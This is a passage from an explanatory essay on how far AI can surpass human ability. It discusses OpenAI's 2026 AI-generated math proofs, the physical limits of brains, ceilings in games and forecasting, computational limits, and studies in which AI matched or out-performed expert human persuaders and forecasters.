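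Neither side's results imply that human ability is the limit. Yue and colleagues argue that the limit is what the original model can do in a great many attempts, and if Yudkowsky is right, that could exceed human ability. Reliability is also a large part of being good at something. A mathematician who finds a proof once in 100 attempts, and cannot tell which attempt succeeded, is much worse than one who finds it every time.

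### Mathematics in 2026

Open problems are a good test of whether a model can go beyond the people it learned from. If a problem really is open, no one has written down the answer, so it cannot have been in the model's training data.

It can be hard to tell whether a problem is open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The problems came from a website run by Thomas Bloom, who explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had usefully found published solutions that Bloom had missed, but it had not produced new ones.

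The claims of 2026 are much larger. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, after its models' scores on existing mathematical tests became too high to be informative. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used an average of about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. The exceptions included some of the most striking results, such as a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

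International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists other famous problems among the claims. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for a computer to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Another contains a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. If even a few of these proofs are correct and new, they go beyond anything that voting or pooling could produce from the mathematical literature, unless the literature already contained the missing steps and nobody had combined them.

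Mathematicians had confirmed very little when the first reports appeared. International Business Times says that they had not confirmed the claims about famous problems, and that a major result typically needs months or years of review. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an independent advisory group consulted by OpenAI confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times says that the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, since nobody could have properly reviewed hundreds of research papers in so short a time.

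People found some errors within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. Those 17 manuscripts are a small fraction of the total, but they reflect only the mistakes found by then.

OpenAI also released versions of many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. Readers can know that these results follow from their assumptions without trusting the model or following its reasoning. People have to check the other 58 per cent themselves, and OpenAI warns that those proofs may contain errors.

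Even with a Lean proof, someone has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem. For example, a theorem about all the solutions of an equation is trivially true if the equation has none, and Lean would accept it. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. As the Erdős episode showed, deciding that a result is new can take a thorough knowledge of the literature.

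A correct proof would also not show how much of the work the model did unaided. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it has not published the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. That doubt about how the proofs were produced is reasonable, but it doesn't affect whether they are correct.

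## How much room there is above human ability

A machine can outperform its makers at a task only if better performance is possible. In The Technium, Kevin Kelly asked why human intelligence could not already be the maximum. He argued that since temperature, space and speed are all finite as far as science knows, reason is probably finite too. He saw no evidence that its limit is far above human ability.

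Kelly may well be right that intelligence has a limit, but the limit could be far above human ability. He also allowed for more room than his question suggests, since he went on to list possible minds that would be superior to people in some way. The first works like a human mind but answers faster.

### The limits of a brain

The main reply to Kelly is that brains have physical limits that computers do not. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put a neuron's peak rate at about 200 signals a second and a microprocessor's at about 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while light can carry them between processors at 300 million metres a second.

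Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. If any two parts of a mind had to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, a brain could be at most 60 centimetres across, but a computer could be 1,500 kilometres across. The birth canal keeps human heads far smaller than either. A brain also has to run on about 20 watts, which must come from food, whereas a 200-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains. According to AISafety.info, most estimates of the brain's computing power are far below that of a present-day data centre, though nobody knows the brain's true figure.

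More hardware does not guarantee more intelligence. A sperm whale's brain weighs about five times as much as a person's. A neuron combines thousands of incoming signals, so each signal it sends may do much more computation than one processor cycle. Engineers can use far more hardware than evolution could, but they still have to work out how to use it well.

Evolutionary history is a better reason to expect room above human ability. Bostrom suggested that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because they started one soon after they became able to. People began farming about 12,000 years ago, and the fewer than 500 generations since then are too few for evolution to have improved the brain very much. If Bostrom is right, human intelligence is closer to the minimum for civilisation than to any maximum, though we can't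 tell from this argument how far away the maximum is.

### Tasks with a ceiling

The amount of room depends on the task. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which people can already play perfectly, there is none.

In checkers, the best people were already close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, the strongest player in the game's history, lost fewer than ten games in over 40 years. Two of those losses were to Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer's team, in a 1992 match that Tinsley won. In 2007, Schaeffer proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no machine could have beaten Tinsley in a game where he made no mistakes.

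Chess had more room above human ability. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, in 2014, and the best programs are now rated about 3600 on lists based on games between computers. The two scales are only loosely comparable, because programs and grandmasters seldom play each other. If they were directly comparable, the gap of about 700 points would mean that Carlsen at his best would score fewer than two points in 100 games against one of these programs.

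But chess programs may now be approaching a ceiling. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 839 of the 1,000 games in their longer match. Organisers of computer tournaments now choose openings that favour one side, because the strongest programs would otherwise draw nearly every game. If a perfect player won five games in 100 against the best program and drew the rest, it would score 52.5 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of only 17 rating points.

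Some tasks have a performance limit set by the world rather than by the difficulty of thinking. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors grow. If an error in today's measurements doubles every two days, halving it gains only two more days of useful forecasts. In the real atmosphere, small errors double faster than large ones, so each further halving gains less time than the last. A more intelligent forecaster can make better forecasts within the 15 days but cannot forecast much further ahead.

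### When speed gains little

Some problems have a perfect answer that even a very fast machine cannot find. Suppose someone has to choose which of n items to pack, and the only method is to try every combination. There are 2^n combinations, so each extra item doubles the work. A machine S times faster can handle only log2 S more items in the same time, so a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more.

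The table compares this with easier kinds of problem, for one computer that does a million steps a second and another that is a million times faster.

| How the work grows | Largest problem in an hour | With a million times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| n steps | 3.6 billion elements | 3.6 quadrillion |
| n² steps | 60,000 elements | 60 million |
| 2^n steps | 31 elements | 51 |

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting human-level AI by 2029, similarly wrote to Kelly that AI improves one level at a time, and that each level takes exponentially more computation and complexity than the last. Kelly took this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the effort was growing exponentially but the results were not. The same pattern is also compatible with steady progress well past the human level, for as long as people can keep increasing the effort.

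Approximate answers often avoid the problem. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, mathematicians have found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns and cities and proved that it is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company. Many routes are nearly perfect, and a program can find one by starting with a poor route and repeatedly making small improvements, such as uncrossing two legs that cross.

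This does not work when a nearly right answer is useless. Someone who guesses 127 digits of a 128-digit binary key correctly still cannot read the message. Searching a million times faster only has the same effect as shortening the key by about 20 digits, to 108. A better method, if one exists, can help much more than speed. In December 2026, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that, according to American security agencies, AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The agencies said that these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Still, a limit based on the best known method can stop holding when somebody finds a better one.

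### Persuasion

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks people already perform close to the best possible level in most of their work. In an interview with EFF, a digital-rights organisation, he said that doctors are limited by what medical research has discovered, and that faster thinking would not change this. He also doubted that any text, however well written, could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe. In a 2025 essay, he and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, describes both predictions as already false or soon to be.

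*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments on 6,923 people. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a non-political chat.

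| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group that person belonged to.

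In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. So Narayanan may be roughly right about how persuasive anyone can be in 50 words, but he underestimated how much a machine could gain by saying more.

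The effects were also mostly temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The rules of the chat may have exaggerated the gap, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. The experiments did not test whether people could be persuaded to act against their own interests, except perhaps by giving a few pence to charity.

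### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds this contest every season for both people and programs. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, according to Hindustan Times. Entrants earn the most points by keeping their predictions close to the truth for a long time. AIs also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

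The best human forecasters may not have entered these contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with a forecasting startup, compares such contests to exhibition matches. Metaculus runs a stricter test. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best programs answer the same questions without seeing each other's predictions, and a score of zero means the teams did equally well. The programs scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, which was too close to zero to show that either team was better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, when four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program, down from nine in the spring.

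The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, the small group of people with the best forecasting records. That comparison is less direct, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do now.

These results are good evidence that AIs have drawn level with the best people, but not yet that they have passed them. One possible reason is that there is little room left. Forecasters often use a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the average penalty is

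p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Skill can reduce only the second part. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster has an average penalty of 0.21, and one who says 60 per cent has 0.22. If the best people are already this close to perfect, no machine can beat them by much. But the programs may instead be passing the human level as they continue to improve, and two seasons of near-equality are too few to tell.

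Other kinds of forecast may leave more room, or at least more for AIs to learn. One example is the conditional question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on such questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still thought them worse than the best superforecasters.

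### Thinking and experiments

Kelly also doubted that greater intelligence would achieve as much as people expect. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking holds back progress. He argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything scientists have written, because the experiments have not been done and cells cannot speed up their metabolism. Physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Simulations are faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, and scientists have to check them against real processes, which take just as long as before.

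The usual reply is that a better thinker needs fewer experiments. The If Anyone Builds It article *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?* predicts machines that think 10,000 times faster than people and generalise more accurately "from fewer harsh lessons". Kelly conceded part of this, writing that simulations can pick out the most promising paths.

The choice of experiments can greatly affect how long it takes to find an answer. Suppose that one of 1,000 samples is contaminated, each test takes a week, and a laboratory can run ten tests at a time. Testing the samples separately takes about 50 weeks on average. A cleverer scientist numbers the samples in binary, using ten digits, and makes ten mixtures. The first contains a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the contaminated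 sample is number 1000000101, the first, eighth and tenth mixtures test positive, which identifies the sample after one week.

No amount of further thought could reduce the time below a week or the number of tests below ten, since nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 samples. The trick also works only if the samples can be mixed. Scientists testing whether a drug extends human life have no comparable shortcut unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

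AlphaFold supports both sides. It has predicted the shapes of over 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have measured one by one. But it learned to do so from about 170,000 shapes that researchers had determined by experiment over several decades. Kelly's objection is therefore a good reason to expect science to speed up less than thinking does, but not a reason to think that machines can't surpass their makers, who have to wait for the same experiments.
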